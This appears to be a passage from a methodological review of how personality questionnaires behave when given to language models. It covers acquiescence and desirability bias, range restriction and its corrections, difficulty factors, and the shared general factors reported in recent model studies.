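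*Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a larger sample. Across 244 models from 49 families that took a Big Five questionnaire, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Comparisons of base and tuned versions also suggested that tuning moved scores toward socially desirable traits.

If tuning gives most models a similar, approved profile, it will reduce the trait differences between them, so bias will account for a larger share of the variance even if each model's bias stays the same. Suppose four models are all very agreeable, two with a trait level of 4.4 and two with 4.6. In each pair, one model has a bias of +0.4 and the other −0.4. The trait variance is 0.01, the bias variance is 0.16, and the bias share is 94%, but all four models still describe themselves as very agreeable.

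Meyer and colleagues call psychological profiles "largely a measurement artifact" in their paper's title. Their results strongly support this for differences between models, so ranking models by extraversion mostly ranks them by response habit unless the questionnaire is balanced. The variance analysis provides no evidence either way about a profile that models share, because it uses only the differences between them.

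Models still differ from one another despite the small trait variance. In *Machine individuality*, ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as arousal and morality. After the researchers removed what the models agreed on and each model's general lean, the remaining reactions on 13 of the scales predicted those on the fourteenth 1.7 to 3.4 times as well within a model as across different models. These model-specific reactions made up 34.0% of the variance for words' gender associations but only 4.8% for valence, which is how pleasant a word seems. Models agreed most about pleasantness, so questions with an obviously approved answer may be poor at revealing differences between them.

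### Neutral profiles and desirable ones

Separately from the bias share, Meyer and colleagues found that their models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale. This seems to conflict with the many studies in which models present themselves as kind, diligent and calm.

The conflict is not simply due to other researchers overlooking acquiescence. *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*, a Digital Trends report on research in *Royal Society Open Science*, describes five chatbots that gave stable and favourable answers to the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2. ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 on open-mindedness in English. Half the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so F (the mean answer to forward-keyed items) must exceed R (the mean answer to reverse-keyed items) by 3.48 to produce that score. Since F cannot exceed 5 and R cannot fall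 below 1, the acquiescence bias must lie between −0.26 and +0.26. ChatGPT-4o must have endorsed most of the forward-keyed items and rejected most of the reverse-keyed ones. This pattern does not show that its answers were accurate, because a desirability bias would produce the same pattern.

The studies tested different models, which probably explains much of the conflict. More than four in five of the models Meyer and colleagues tested were open-weight, and half of those had roughly 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. A model that repeats one number regardless of the items' content gets an estimated trait of exactly 3, whichever number it repeats. A model that does this only some of the time gets an estimate closer to 3 than it otherwise would. Suppose a model would score 4.8 on agreeableness but answers 4 regardless of content on half the forward-worded items and half the reverse-worded ones.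 Its forward mean is 4.4 and its reverse mean is 2.6, so its estimated trait drops to 3.9 and its bias rises to 0.5. A group with many such models will look more neutral than a group of leading chatbots.

Shirakashi (2025), in a study published on a personal website, tested eight mostly larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They averaged 4.79 on conscientiousness, 4.53 on agreeableness and 1.25 on neuroticism on the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which contains reverse-keyed items.

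Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Within the open-weight group, absolute bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of model size (−0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait), and the correlation was never significant. Smaller models can also produce a desirable profile. *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (Nautilus, 2026) reports on an experiment in which seven chatbots, including the fairly small Phi-3 and Orca-2, described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than 70 people described themselves. These are group averages, so one or two of the smaller models may have been neutral.

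Another difference is that Meyer and colleagues presented each item in a fresh session, which may have avoided much of the shift that GPT-4 showed in the batch-size experiment. But fresh sessions can't be a general explanation either. AI Psychometrics Lab (2026), a small project that also gave every question its own session, found that chat models converged on high conscientiousness and agreeableness. Chittem and colleagues and Song and colleagues also found very desirable scores with one item per prompt.

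Meyer and colleagues ran some of their tests with earlier items visible, and the link between reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency remained. That result concerns how answers correlate across models, so it doesn't show whether seeing the earlier items also moved the average model's answers toward the socially desirable end of the scale, as batching did for GPT-4.

The instructions may have contributed too. Meyer and colleagues told each model to act as a respondent and kept the wording that people receive. A model may take this as a request to imitate an ordinary person, and so give less flattering answers. This may also explain the high neuroticism scores in the Russian study.

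These explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is that models respond only weakly to item content, the midpoint profiles should appear mainly in models with a large directional bias, and the least biased models should have more socially desirable profiles. If the cause is presenting items one at a time, the same models should move toward the approved end when they see the items together. If the cause is the instruction to act as a respondent, removing it should move the models toward that end even when items are presented one at a time.

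## How narrow score ranges weaken correlations and reliability

Correlations depend on differences between respondents. If preference tuning leaves models with similar scores, correlations across those models can be weak even when the questionnaire measures the trait well.

The effect of a narrow score range depends on its cause. In range restriction, respondents vary less than the population of interest, so noise can obscure the small differences that remain. A ceiling effect can hide large differences among the highest scorers. An item that every model answers identically gives no information about how the models differ, and researchers usually have to remove it before analysing the rest.

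### Thorndike's formula

Psychologists first met range restriction in selection. A university that wants to know how well its entrance test predicts grades has grades only for the students it admitted, most of whom scored well on the test. R. L. Thorndike published the standard correction in 1949, building on work by Karl Pearson. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, express the degree of restriction as u, the standard deviation in the restricted group divided by the standard deviation in the full population. If the correlation in the full population is r, the correlation in the restricted group is

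r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Suppose test scores and grades correlate at 0.60 among all applicants, and admitted students' test scores have half the spread of applicants' scores, so u = 0.5. The correlation among admitted students is then 0.30/√(1 − 0.36 + 0.09) = 0.30/0.854, or 0.35. It is lower because test scores vary less among admitted students, while everything else that affects grades varies as much as before. Each extra point on the test still goes with the same gain in grades.

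The correction runs the formula backwards. With U = 1/u,

r = Ur′ / √(1 + (U² − 1)r′²)

which turns 0.35 back into 0.60.

Thorndike also reported a case that shows how selection affects correlations, described by Carretta and Ree (2021) in *Correction for Range Restriction*. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps let 1,036 men into pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. In the full group, every test correlated significantly with success in training. Among the men who would have passed the standards in force at the end of the war, some tests had no significant correlation with success, and one test's correlation was negative, though it was positive in the full group.

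Thorndike's formula for a single test can't produce such a reversal, because u is always positive. A reversal can happen when selection combines several tests, since a candidate who gets in despite a low score on one must have done well on the others. Researchers who study only the top models on a leaderboard that combines several abilities select in much the same way.

### Lost reliability

A narrower group also lowers reliability, provided the noise stays the same. Set the variance of scores in the full population to 1 and the reliability to 0.85, so that 0.85 of the variance comes from the trait and 0.15 from noise. Halving the standard deviation cuts the total variance to 0.25. The noise still takes up 0.15 of that, which leaves 0.10 for the trait, and reliability falls to 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. In general,

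restricted reliability = 1 − (1 − full reliability) / u²

The spread of the trait has shrunk to about 34% of its original size. With these numbers, u cannot fall below √0.15, or about 0.39, because at that point all the remaining variation in scores is noise.

Hunter and colleagues apply this to 425 studies of an intelligence test among American workers. The workers' scores were on average 67% as spread out as the applicants', which implies that a test with a reliability of 0.81 among applicants had a reliability of 0.57 among workers.

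The two calculations assume different kinds of selection. Thorndike's formula applies to direct selection on test scores, as when a university admits everyone above a cut-off. Some people then get in because measurement error raised their scores. Among those admitted, error becomes negatively correlated with true ability (at −0.47 in an example from Hunter and colleagues), so reliability no longer has a clear meaning in that group. The reliability formula applies to indirect selection, which narrows the range of the trait without changing the measurement error.

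Indirect selection lowers correlations more than direct selection does. If scores on the questionnaire with a reliability of 0.85 correlate at 0.60 with some behaviour, halving their spread through indirect selection lowers the correlation to about 0.18, compared with 0.35 under direct selection. Thorndike's correction would raise 0.18 only to 0.34, well below the true 0.60. Hunter and colleagues estimate that using this correction for indirect selection led earlier reviews to understate the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

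### When narrow scores look reliable

Language models don't always follow the constant-noise formula. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared people's answers to questionnaires on work performance and work engagement with those of 37 models acting as survey respondents. The median model's answers to an item had 55% of the human standard deviation on the first questionnaire and 47% on the second, even though the prompt warned against giving socially desirable answers. Cronbach's alpha was above the human value in 79% of comparisons, with a median difference of 0.05, although with constant noise it should have fallen sharply.

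A narrow spread alone would lower alpha, although the study attributes the high alphas to it. The noise must have shrunk proportionally more than the trait variance. Suppose that people's scores have a variance of 1 and an alpha of 0.85, and that a model's scores have half the standard deviation and an alpha of 0.90. The model's noise variance is then 0.025, a sixth of the human 0.15, while its consistent variance is 0.225, about a quarter of the human 0.85.

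Noise is unusually easy to reduce in a language model, because a low temperature removes most of the randomness in its replies and averaging repeated replies removes more. Alpha also counts a respondent's particular reactions to single items as noise, and *Plausible but Not Valid* found few of these. A model tended to take a persona as pointing in one direction and to answer all the items accordingly, even those that people treat as separate. The high alphas therefore reflect a lack of human complexity as much as good measurement.

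In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with two types of persona at temperature 0. With 150 short, varied self-descriptions, all but two of GPT-3.5's subscales and all of GPT-4's had an alpha of at least 0.70. With 1,000 personas built mostly from the demographic details of real people, only three of 13 subscales reached that level for GPT-3.5 and four for GPT-4. Answers from the demographic personas were also skewed toward the desirable end. Age, income and number of children may have little effect on how a model answers questions about kindness or diligence. Trait scores would then vary little between personas, which would lower alpha. Petrov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

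Some questionnaires separate models well. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* checked whether floors, ceilings or a lack of variance could explain weak correlations between self-reports and behaviour. Models kept nearly the same ranking across conditions, with intraclass correlations from 0.83 to 1.00, and they differed significantly in 45 of 46 comparisons. Scores for perceived social pressure separated the models least and were also more weakly linked to stated intentions, as range restriction would predict. However, a ranking can be stable even when the scores are close together, as when three models score 4.50, 4.55 and 4.60 every time.

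### Factors in a narrower group

Meredith (1964), in *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, showed that if a factor model holds in a population, answers depend on the factors in the same way in every subgroup formed by selection. For this to hold, the selection must not act directly on the observed answers or remove a dimension of variation altogether.

Narrowing the range of a trait leaves the unstandardised factor loadings unchanged but shrinks the correlations between items and factors. Suppose an answer rises by 0.8 for each unit of the trait, with a trait variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.36. The standardised loading is 0.8. If selection halves the standard deviation of the trait, the answer still rises by 0.8 per unit, but the standardised loading falls to 0.4 / √0.52, or about 0.55. Researchers who discard items with low loadings might then discard a good item.

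A narrow score range can also lower correlations between factors. In an invented but realistic example from Carretta and Ree, two kinds of intelligence correlate at 0.705 among selected military recruits and at 0.911 after correction for the narrow range. An analyst who saw only the recruits' scores would treat two nearly identical abilities as fairly distinct.

Meredith's second condition matters most for language models. If every model were equally agreeable, no agreeableness factor could appear in a comparison of models, even if the items measured agreeableness well. A missing factor is therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire fails to measure the trait, unless the models are known to differ in it.

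### Ceilings and difficulty factors

A ceiling changes the shape of the score distribution as well as its spread. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite research on memory tests in which low ceilings led to underestimates of the mean and standard deviation, and weakened reliability and validity.

Ceilings can also create extra factors. Ferguson showed in 1941 that the more two test items differ in difficulty, the lower their highest possible correlation. On a personality questionnaire, an "easy" item is one that almost everyone endorses. Imagine four yes-or-no items that measure kindness without any noise. Everyone above a low threshold of kindness says yes to items A and B, which is 90% of respondents, and everyone above a high threshold says yes to C and D, which is 10%. The correlations are:

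| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |

A factor analysis of this table finds two factors, although kindness alone determines every answer. The easy items form one factor because their answers pile up at one end of the scale, and the hard items form the other because theirs pile up at the opposite end. Psychologists call these "difficulty factors". Wherry and Gaylord, in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, described Ferguson's result as a dilemma for factor analysts.

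The effect also occurs on 5-point scales. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, cite a case in which two continuous variables correlated at 0.75 but their 5-point versions correlated at only 0.25. The loss is greatest when two items are skewed in opposite directions. They also simulated 2,400 datasets, each with a single underlying factor, and found that common methods very often indicated more than one. The risk grew with the number of items and with the differences in skew between them. It was also slightly higher when the answers contained less random noise, which is a reason for caution with models run at low temperatures.

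In the scores that Chittem and colleagues reported, warmth items were near the ceiling and gregariousness items were near the midpoint. Such items could therefore load on separate factors partly because their answers cluster at different points on the scale. Reverse keying alone does not cause this, because a reverse-keyed item with most answers at 1 has most answers at 5 after flipping, just like a forward-keyed item at the ceiling.

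One remedy is the polychoric correlation, which treats each answer as a coarse reading of a continuous, normally distributed variable and estimates how strongly those hidden variables correlate. For two yes-or-no items, it uses the share of people who gave each of the four combinations of answers. Van der Eijk and Rose found that using polychoric correlations reduced the number of false factors but did not eliminate them.

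Polychoric correlations need a lot of data. Brandenburg (2024), in *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables*, explains that they vary more from sample to sample than ordinary correlations, especially when the answers are lopsided. In Brandenburg's simulations, polychoric correlations counted the factors more accurately for yes-or-no items and for samples of 500, while ordinary correlations did best for items with four answer options and similar difficulty. Comparisons between models often have only 25 to 56 rows. Marôco, in *Factor Analysis of Ordinal Items*, warns that methods based on polychoric correlations can produce artefacts when the data are severely skewed.

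Another remedy treats answers at the ceiling as censored, so that a recorded 5 means "5 or more". *Tobit factor analysis* (Muthén, 1989) assumes that the underlying scores follow a normal distribution and uses the observed part of that distribution to estimate the correlations between items, which then go into the factor analysis.

Both methods need some variation in the answers. If 70% of models answer 5 and the rest are spread over 3 and 4, the lower answers provide clues about the hidden distribution. If all of them answer 5, the data are consistent with any spread of hidden scores above the ceiling and any correlation with another item.

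### Items that every model answers alike

An item that always gets the same answer has an undefined correlation with any other item, because the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers have to drop such items to compute a correlation matrix, and several studies of language models have done so.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), the model Flan-PaLMChilla 62B gave the same answer to each of two items in all 1,250 simulated-participant prompts. The researchers removed both items before computing the reliability of its conscientiousness and openness scores. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the 25 models' average answers to each of four items lay within half a point of one another. The study kept these items for its factor analysis to avoid biasing the result, but later dropped them because they had low loadings.

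The most extreme case comes from Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, who gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. For each questionnaire, they kept only the models that had answered every item, then removed the items on which those models all agreed. Only two models answered every item of the COPE, a questionnaire about coping with stress. They agreed on 30 items, which left 30 for analysis. With two respondents, any two of the remaining items correlate at exactly +1 or −1, so these correlations provide no information about coping. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from so few models are unstable.

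Removing constant items changes the level and meaning of the total score but not how models rank on it, because a constant item adds the same number of points to every model's total. Suppose every model answers 5 to four of ten agreeableness items, and one model averages 3.5 on the other six. Its score is 4.1 on the full scale and 3.5 on the shortened one. Compared with human norms for the full scale, the shortened score makes the model look less agreeable than its full score does.

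Dropping items that all models answer alike may also change which part of the trait the scale covers. If all models score equally high on politeness and sympathy but differ on trust in people, the shortened scale mostly measures trust. Another group of models may answer other items alike, which would leave a different scale with the same name. Studies that drop items should therefore list them, report the models' shared answers, and use the full scale to compare averages.

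### Whether the correction works for models

Besides a value of u, the textbook correction requires three conditions, which Gross and Fleischman state in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. The outcome must rise in a straight line with the test score, its scatter must be equal at every score, and selection must depend on the test score alone. A ceiling on scores can violate the first condition by making the relationship curved. *Skew and kurtosis distort range restriction adjustments* raises the related problem of scores with unusual distributions.

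Correction may still improve the estimates despite these problems. Carretta and Ree cite a study of 147,288 US Navy test-takers in which every corrected correlation was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one, even under severe selection. But the Navy study involved selection from a known group, whereas preference training changes the respondents themselves and may change the relationship between their answers and their behaviour.

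Suppose scores and behaviour correlate at 0.60 across a set of base models, and training moves every model's score halfway toward the group average without affecting the differences in behaviour. The spread of scores halves, but the correlation stays at 0.60 because shrinking all the score differences by the same proportion doesn't change it. Thorndike's correction with u = 0.5 would wrongly raise it to 0.83. If training instead teaches every model the same approved answers and leaves only random variation around them, the correlation drops to zero, and the correction returns zero whatever the original relationship was.

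The correction formula could work for a subset of existing models. If a researcher chose ten models from a list of 200 because of their agreeableness scores, the formula would estimate the correlation across all 200, but not what the correlation would have been without tuning.

Correcting for a wider population requires defining that population, and nobody has done so for language models. It could include every model ever released, only those in common use, or every modified copy on a public website. Adding a thousand near-copies of one Llama model would shrink the spread of scores even if the other models stayed the same. Carretta and Ree advise using the group the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. For a law school's admissions test, that group is the school's own applicants, and using national norms would probably correct too much.

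Base models are the most natural reference for the effect of tuning, since each tuned model was made from a known base model. But using their spread assumes that differences in their scores reflect traits, which is doubtful. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* found unacceptable reliability in the open base models it tested, whatever their size. Suppose that base models have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.30, while their tuned versions have 0.5 and 0.85. The raw ratio is u = 0.5, but most of this apparent narrowing comes from a loss of noise, because the trait's standard deviation has only fallen from 0.55 to 0.46, a ratio of 0.84.

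Since the researcher chooses how much personas vary, their spread is a suitable reference only for conclusions about one model playing a defined set of characters. In a variant of this approach, Plisiecki and colleagues took each item's variance between models under a neutral prompt and divided it by the variance when the models answered as a typical human. Models differed less in the human role on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, among others, perhaps because asking for a typical person's answers encouraged conventional ones.

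Human norms are the easiest to obtain, and they are suitable for simple descriptions, such as the finding that models vary about half as much as people on work questionnaires. Using them in Thorndike's range-restriction formula would treat language models as people selected for their scores. Raw spreads between models can also mislead, because they include the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured.

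The choice of reference group can greatly change the corrected correlation. An observed correlation of 0.20 is corrected to 0.22 with u = 0.9, 0.38 with u = 0.5 and 0.56 with u = 0.3. Carretta and Ree recommend reporting corrected and uncorrected correlations together. For language models, the uncorrected figure should be the main result, along with the standard deviation of each scale and the share of answers at its end. Any corrected figure is an estimate that depends on the chosen reference group and on treating training as if it were selection.

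## How shared response biases create false factors

Two questionnaire scores can correlate because the traits behind them go together, or because one habit of answering affects both. Factor analysis starts from the correlations, so it finds a factor in either case. Psychologists use the term "method factor" for a factor that comes from how questions are asked or answered. A narrow range of scores usually weakens correlations, but a shared bias strengthens them, and its effect can be greatest when the traits themselves hardly vary.

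### A general factor from five unrelated traits

Take the Big Five, with neuroticism scored in reverse as emotional stability, so that a high score is desirable on every trait. Assume that the five traits are completely uncorrelated, but that respondents differ in how far they lean toward approved answers. Each score is

score = √0.6 × T + √0.4 × D

where T is the trait the score is meant to measure, D is the respondent's desirability tendency, and both have a variance of 1. The trait supplies 60% of the variance and the shared tendency 40%. Two scores have only D in common, so each of the ten pairs correlates at √0.4 × √0.4 = 0.40.

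Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. When k scores all correlate at r, this first component takes a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five scores all correlate with one another at r = 0.40, the first principal component explains 2.6 / 5, or 52%, of their total variance. Without the shared response bias, it would explain 20%. An analyst who saw 52% might well report a general factor of good character, even though the five traits are unrelated.

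Now cut the trait variance to a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.15, and leave the desirability tendency alone. The correlation rises to 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73, and the first component takes 78%:

| Case | Trait variance | Desirability variance | Correlation between scores | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared tendency | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Shared tendency | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 52% |
| Trait variance cut to a quarter | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 78% |
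| Both cut to a quarter | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 52% |

The effect of preference tuning therefore depends on which differences between models it reduces. A false factor appears only if models lean toward approved answers to different degrees. If tuning moved every model the same distance toward those answers, the averages would change but D would not vary between models.

The correlations could look the same if D were a real difference between models rather than a response bias. More thorough training, for example, might make one model kinder, more diligent and calmer than another. A large first component is therefore not evidence for either explanation, and deciding between them requires other evidence.

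### How acquiescence splits one trait in two

Acquiescence can produce two factors where there is only one trait. If we split each answer into trait and bias, as earlier, flipping the reverse-keyed answers gives the trait the same sign in every item but gives the bias opposite signs in forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Let t be the trait variance, b the bias variance and n the noise variance in a single item, with t + b + n = 1. Two items with the same keying correlate at t + b, and two with opposite keying at t − b.

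The table applies this to ten items, five of each kind, with n = 0.30 throughout:

| Trait variance | Bias variance | Correlation, same keying | Correlation, opposite keying | Trait component | Keying component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 13% | 63% |

The first row resembles people, and the last resembles the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, where bias accounted for most of the differences. A common rule is to keep every component that accounts for more variance than a single item (10% here), which would leave an analyst with two components in all three rows. In the middle row, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items form two uncorrelated clusters, and someone who did not look at the keying might give them different names. In the last row, the keying component comes first,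 and the trait looks like a minor residual component.

When a questionnaire measures several traits, the same bias affects answers about all of them. Reverse-keyed items about honesty, diligence and curiosity can therefore load on one factor, even though they have nothing in common except their keying.

### Ideal employees and neutral items

The best-known human example of a factor that depends on the testing situation comes from job applicants. Schmit and Ryan (1993), in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, fitted the five-factor model to students' and applicants' answers to the same questionnaire. The model fitted the students but not the applicants, whose answers suggested an additional "ideal-employee" factor. According to Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues (2012), in *Responding to personality tests in a selection context*, this factor drew on items from different traits that describe a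 good hire, such as being hard-working, courteous, organised and self-reliant. The items still loaded on their own Big Five factors.

Later studies found the extra factor, or unusually high correlations between scales, in several other groups of applicants. However, *Personality Test Validation Research* compared applicants with current employees and found almost no difference in how strongly their traits correlated.

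Klehe and colleagues doubt that the ideal-employee factor is merely a method effect. Their stronger evidence comes from a simulated selection process in which 149 people completed Big Five questionnaires and work simulations that measured managerial performance. Participants differed in how well they could work out what the selectors were looking for. This ability helped explain why the factor was related to performance, even after the researchers controlled for general mental ability. They also point out that some items load on the factor more than others, but this is weak evidence because items differ in how desirable they are, so a desirability tendency alone would load unevenly.

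The factor therefore reflected a real social skill among the applicants, not how diligent or calm they were. Language models may have a similar skill, since their Dark Triad scores changed with the job description.

Rewording items is a more direct test because it changes how desirable they are without changing who answers them. In *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009) showed that a single general factor explained almost all the overlap between the five traits on three questionnaires, and that this factor was related to social desirability. When they rephrased the items of one questionnaire to sound more neutral, the five factors remained. People high in social desirability changed their answers considerably more than people low in it, who answered the two versions in much the same way.

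In a later study, Bäckström and Björklund found a robust general factor in an ordinary questionnaire and an unreliable one in a neutrally worded version. When they made the neutral items evaluative again, the factor came back. This is good evidence that evaluative wording causes most of the factor. Features of wording other than desirability may also matter, because *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* (2020) traces another general factor to items about how competently people do things.

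Some psychologists reply that part of the general factor reflects real differences, since some people may be more stable, friendly and reliable than others. *Social desirability in personality inventories*, which isolated an evaluative factor by comparing answers to ordinary and neutral items, has results on both sides. The factor in people's self-ratings did not correlate with the one in their peers' ratings of them, which is evidence against the view that it reflects a generally good character visible to others. But the factor also added information beyond the Big Five, so it was not just noise. *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized* suggests that removing the factor loses little of practical value. A neutral questionnaire was related to three sets of behaviours about as strongly as the original, although people had rated those behaviours themselves.

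### Early factor analyses of language models

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 different personas. None of the models reproduced the five human factors in any setting. GPT-4's answers partly separated forward-keyed items from reverse-keyed ones. Llama 2's answers fell into two components when the researchers dropped the personas and varied only the first answer.

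They also ran confirmatory factor analyses, which test a structure specified in advance. The comparative fit index, one measure of fit, has a maximum of 1, and values of at least 0.95 are conventionally considered acceptable. When the factor model had three subscales for each trait, the index averaged 0.90 for human answers and reached only 0.55 for GPT-4's. Adding an acquiescence factor brought the human data to an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit, but the calculation did not converge for the language models. This failure isn't evidence for or against acquiescence, because it left no estimates to interpret.

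Llama 2's high reliability concealed how poorly its answers fit a model with one factor per trait. Its average alpha was 0.94 when it could see its earlier answers, but the fit index was only 0.49.

Petrov and colleagues found the pattern that the five-trait derivation predicts. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played personas based on short self-descriptions, their Big Five scores correlated much more strongly with one another than people's scores do. In the confirmatory analyses, items tended to load more weakly on their own traits, and the traits overlapped more. For GPT-4 with demographic personas, the estimation failed, most likely because the traits overlapped so much.

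In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used repeated runs instead of personas. They collected 401 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1, and compared them with the answers of 365 people. One questionnaire was the HEXACO-60, which measures honesty-humility and five traits similar to the Big Five. The other covered dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

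GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, each model's answers to the different items on the dark-trait questionnaire had too little in common to be worth factoring. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis, which does not assume a structure, gave both models a first factor consisting almost entirely of reverse-scored items. New sets of answers at ten fixed temperatures produced no sensible structure either.

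There was little reason to expect repeated runs of GPT-4 to vary in conscientiousness as people do, so the absence of the factors found in human data is only weak evidence that models lack such traits. The keying factor is more informative. All the items were in one prompt, so a run that by chance began with high answers may have kept giving them, though Peereboom and colleagues did not test this explanation.

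The models' total scores show how easily a false structure can look valid. In people, honesty-humility correlated at −0.33 to −0.57 with the four dark traits. GPT-4's correlations were weaker but also negative, from −0.22 to −0.24, so a researcher looking only at totals could have taken them as support for the questionnaires. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlations were positive and almost identical, at 0.40 or 0.41 for all four traits. This uniformity suggests that one shared tendency influenced all four dark scores.

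### Synthetic employees in 2026

The August 2026 audit *Plausible but Not Valid* extends the evidence to 37 newer models. It used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered four questionnaires on their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model received up to 11 facts, such as age, education and position, about each of 100 of these employees and answered as that person.

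A bifactor analysis divided the variance the items shared between one general factor and several narrower factors. On each of the four questionnaires, the general factor's share was on average 0.08 to 0.12 higher in the models than in people. The general factor is therefore inflated in the models, but the narrower factors still account for some of the shared variance.

The models also separated the subscales poorly. The audit measured this with the ratio of correlations between items from different subscales to correlations between items from the same subscale. If items correlate at 0.45 across two subscales and 0.50 within each, the ratio is 0.90, and the two subscales measure nearly the same thing. Values of 0.85 or more count as poor separation. On average, 67% of the models' subscale pairs reached that level, compared with 33% in people. Only Qwen3.5 397B did as well as the human sample.

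Acquiescence is an unlikely explanation. The models' average tendency to agree was only 0.24 human standard deviations above people's. In all 31 models tested repeatedly, raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite when each row of data was a different model. A persona gives the model content to respond to, so differences between personas can outweigh the model's response habits.

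The audit's hypothesis is that models take a persona as pointing in one direction, which would also explain their high alphas. A related hypothesis, from the derivation, is that models portray specific differences between people too weakly but keep the general contrast between good and bad employees.

The models reproduced some of the human factor structure. The audit compared factor loadings in models and people, then shuffled the item labels to measure how much similarity would arise by chance. For work performance, the average similarity was 0.83, compared with 0.37 by chance, and all 30 models with a usable solution passed the test. On some questionnaires, though, a high similarity score can mean very little because chance similarity is also high. For work engagement, the average was 0.86, but chance produced 0.76, and ten of the 37 models failed.

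False correlations also affect later analyses. In a mediation analysis, researchers test whether X influences Y through M by multiplying the effect of X on M by the effect of M on Y. If all three scores correlate at r only because of a shared tendency, this indirect effect is r² / (1 + r), which is 0.11 when r is 0.40 and 0.31 when r is 0.73, even though none of the three influences another. The audit tested seven paths that had no significant indirect effect in people, and found a significant effect on four of them in the models' pooled answers. It did not test whether the inflated general factor caused this.

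### One component across 45 questionnaires

In the broadest study so far, from May 2026, Plisiecki and colleagues looked for a shared dimension in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, well-being and other subjects. Each prompt contained one item, and the main version of the prompt did not specify who was answering. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and ran a principal component analysis on these scores.

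The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. The first component would account for the same share if every pair of the 45 scores had a correlation of about 0.46. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than 0.50 in absolute value. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score on this component, −10.34, and Cohere's small Command R7B had the highest, 8.05. Models from the same developer could be far apart, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.54).

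To find out what the component reflects, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. For 289 of these items, the researchers could compute how strongly the models' answers correlated with the component. They then related these correlations to the ratings, first one property at a time and then all six together:

| Property of the item | Simple correlation | Coefficient with all six together |
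|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Observable behaviour | −0.227 | Interval includes zero |
| Beliefs and judgments | −0.052 | Interval includes zero |
| Dependence on human circumstances | −0.031 | Interval includes zero |
| Pleasantness | −0.316 | Interval includes zero |
| Social desirability | −0.385 | −0.406 |

A coefficient (β) of 0.233 means that, with the other ratings held fixed, an item's link to the component was 0.233 standard deviations more positive for each standard deviation increase in its inner-life rating. Models at the high end of the component thus tended to endorse statements that describe feelings and sensations or make the respondent look bad, while models at the low end tended to deny an inner life and present themselves well. Plisiecki and colleagues call this the "Pinocchio dimension".

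The six ratings together explained 22.1% of the variation in the items' links to the component. This figure describes variation between items, not differences between models.

The results of prompting models to answer as a typical human support the inner-life interpretation. The prompt cut an item's typical variance between models by about 61%. The researchers then rescored each model's original answers, giving more weight to items on which the prompt had most reduced disagreement, and these scores correlated at 0.864 with the component. Both measures use the same original answers, so a strong correlation was likely from the start. Another possible explanation is that the prompt pulled models toward conventional answers, although the pattern held when the researchers accounted for an overall loss of variance.

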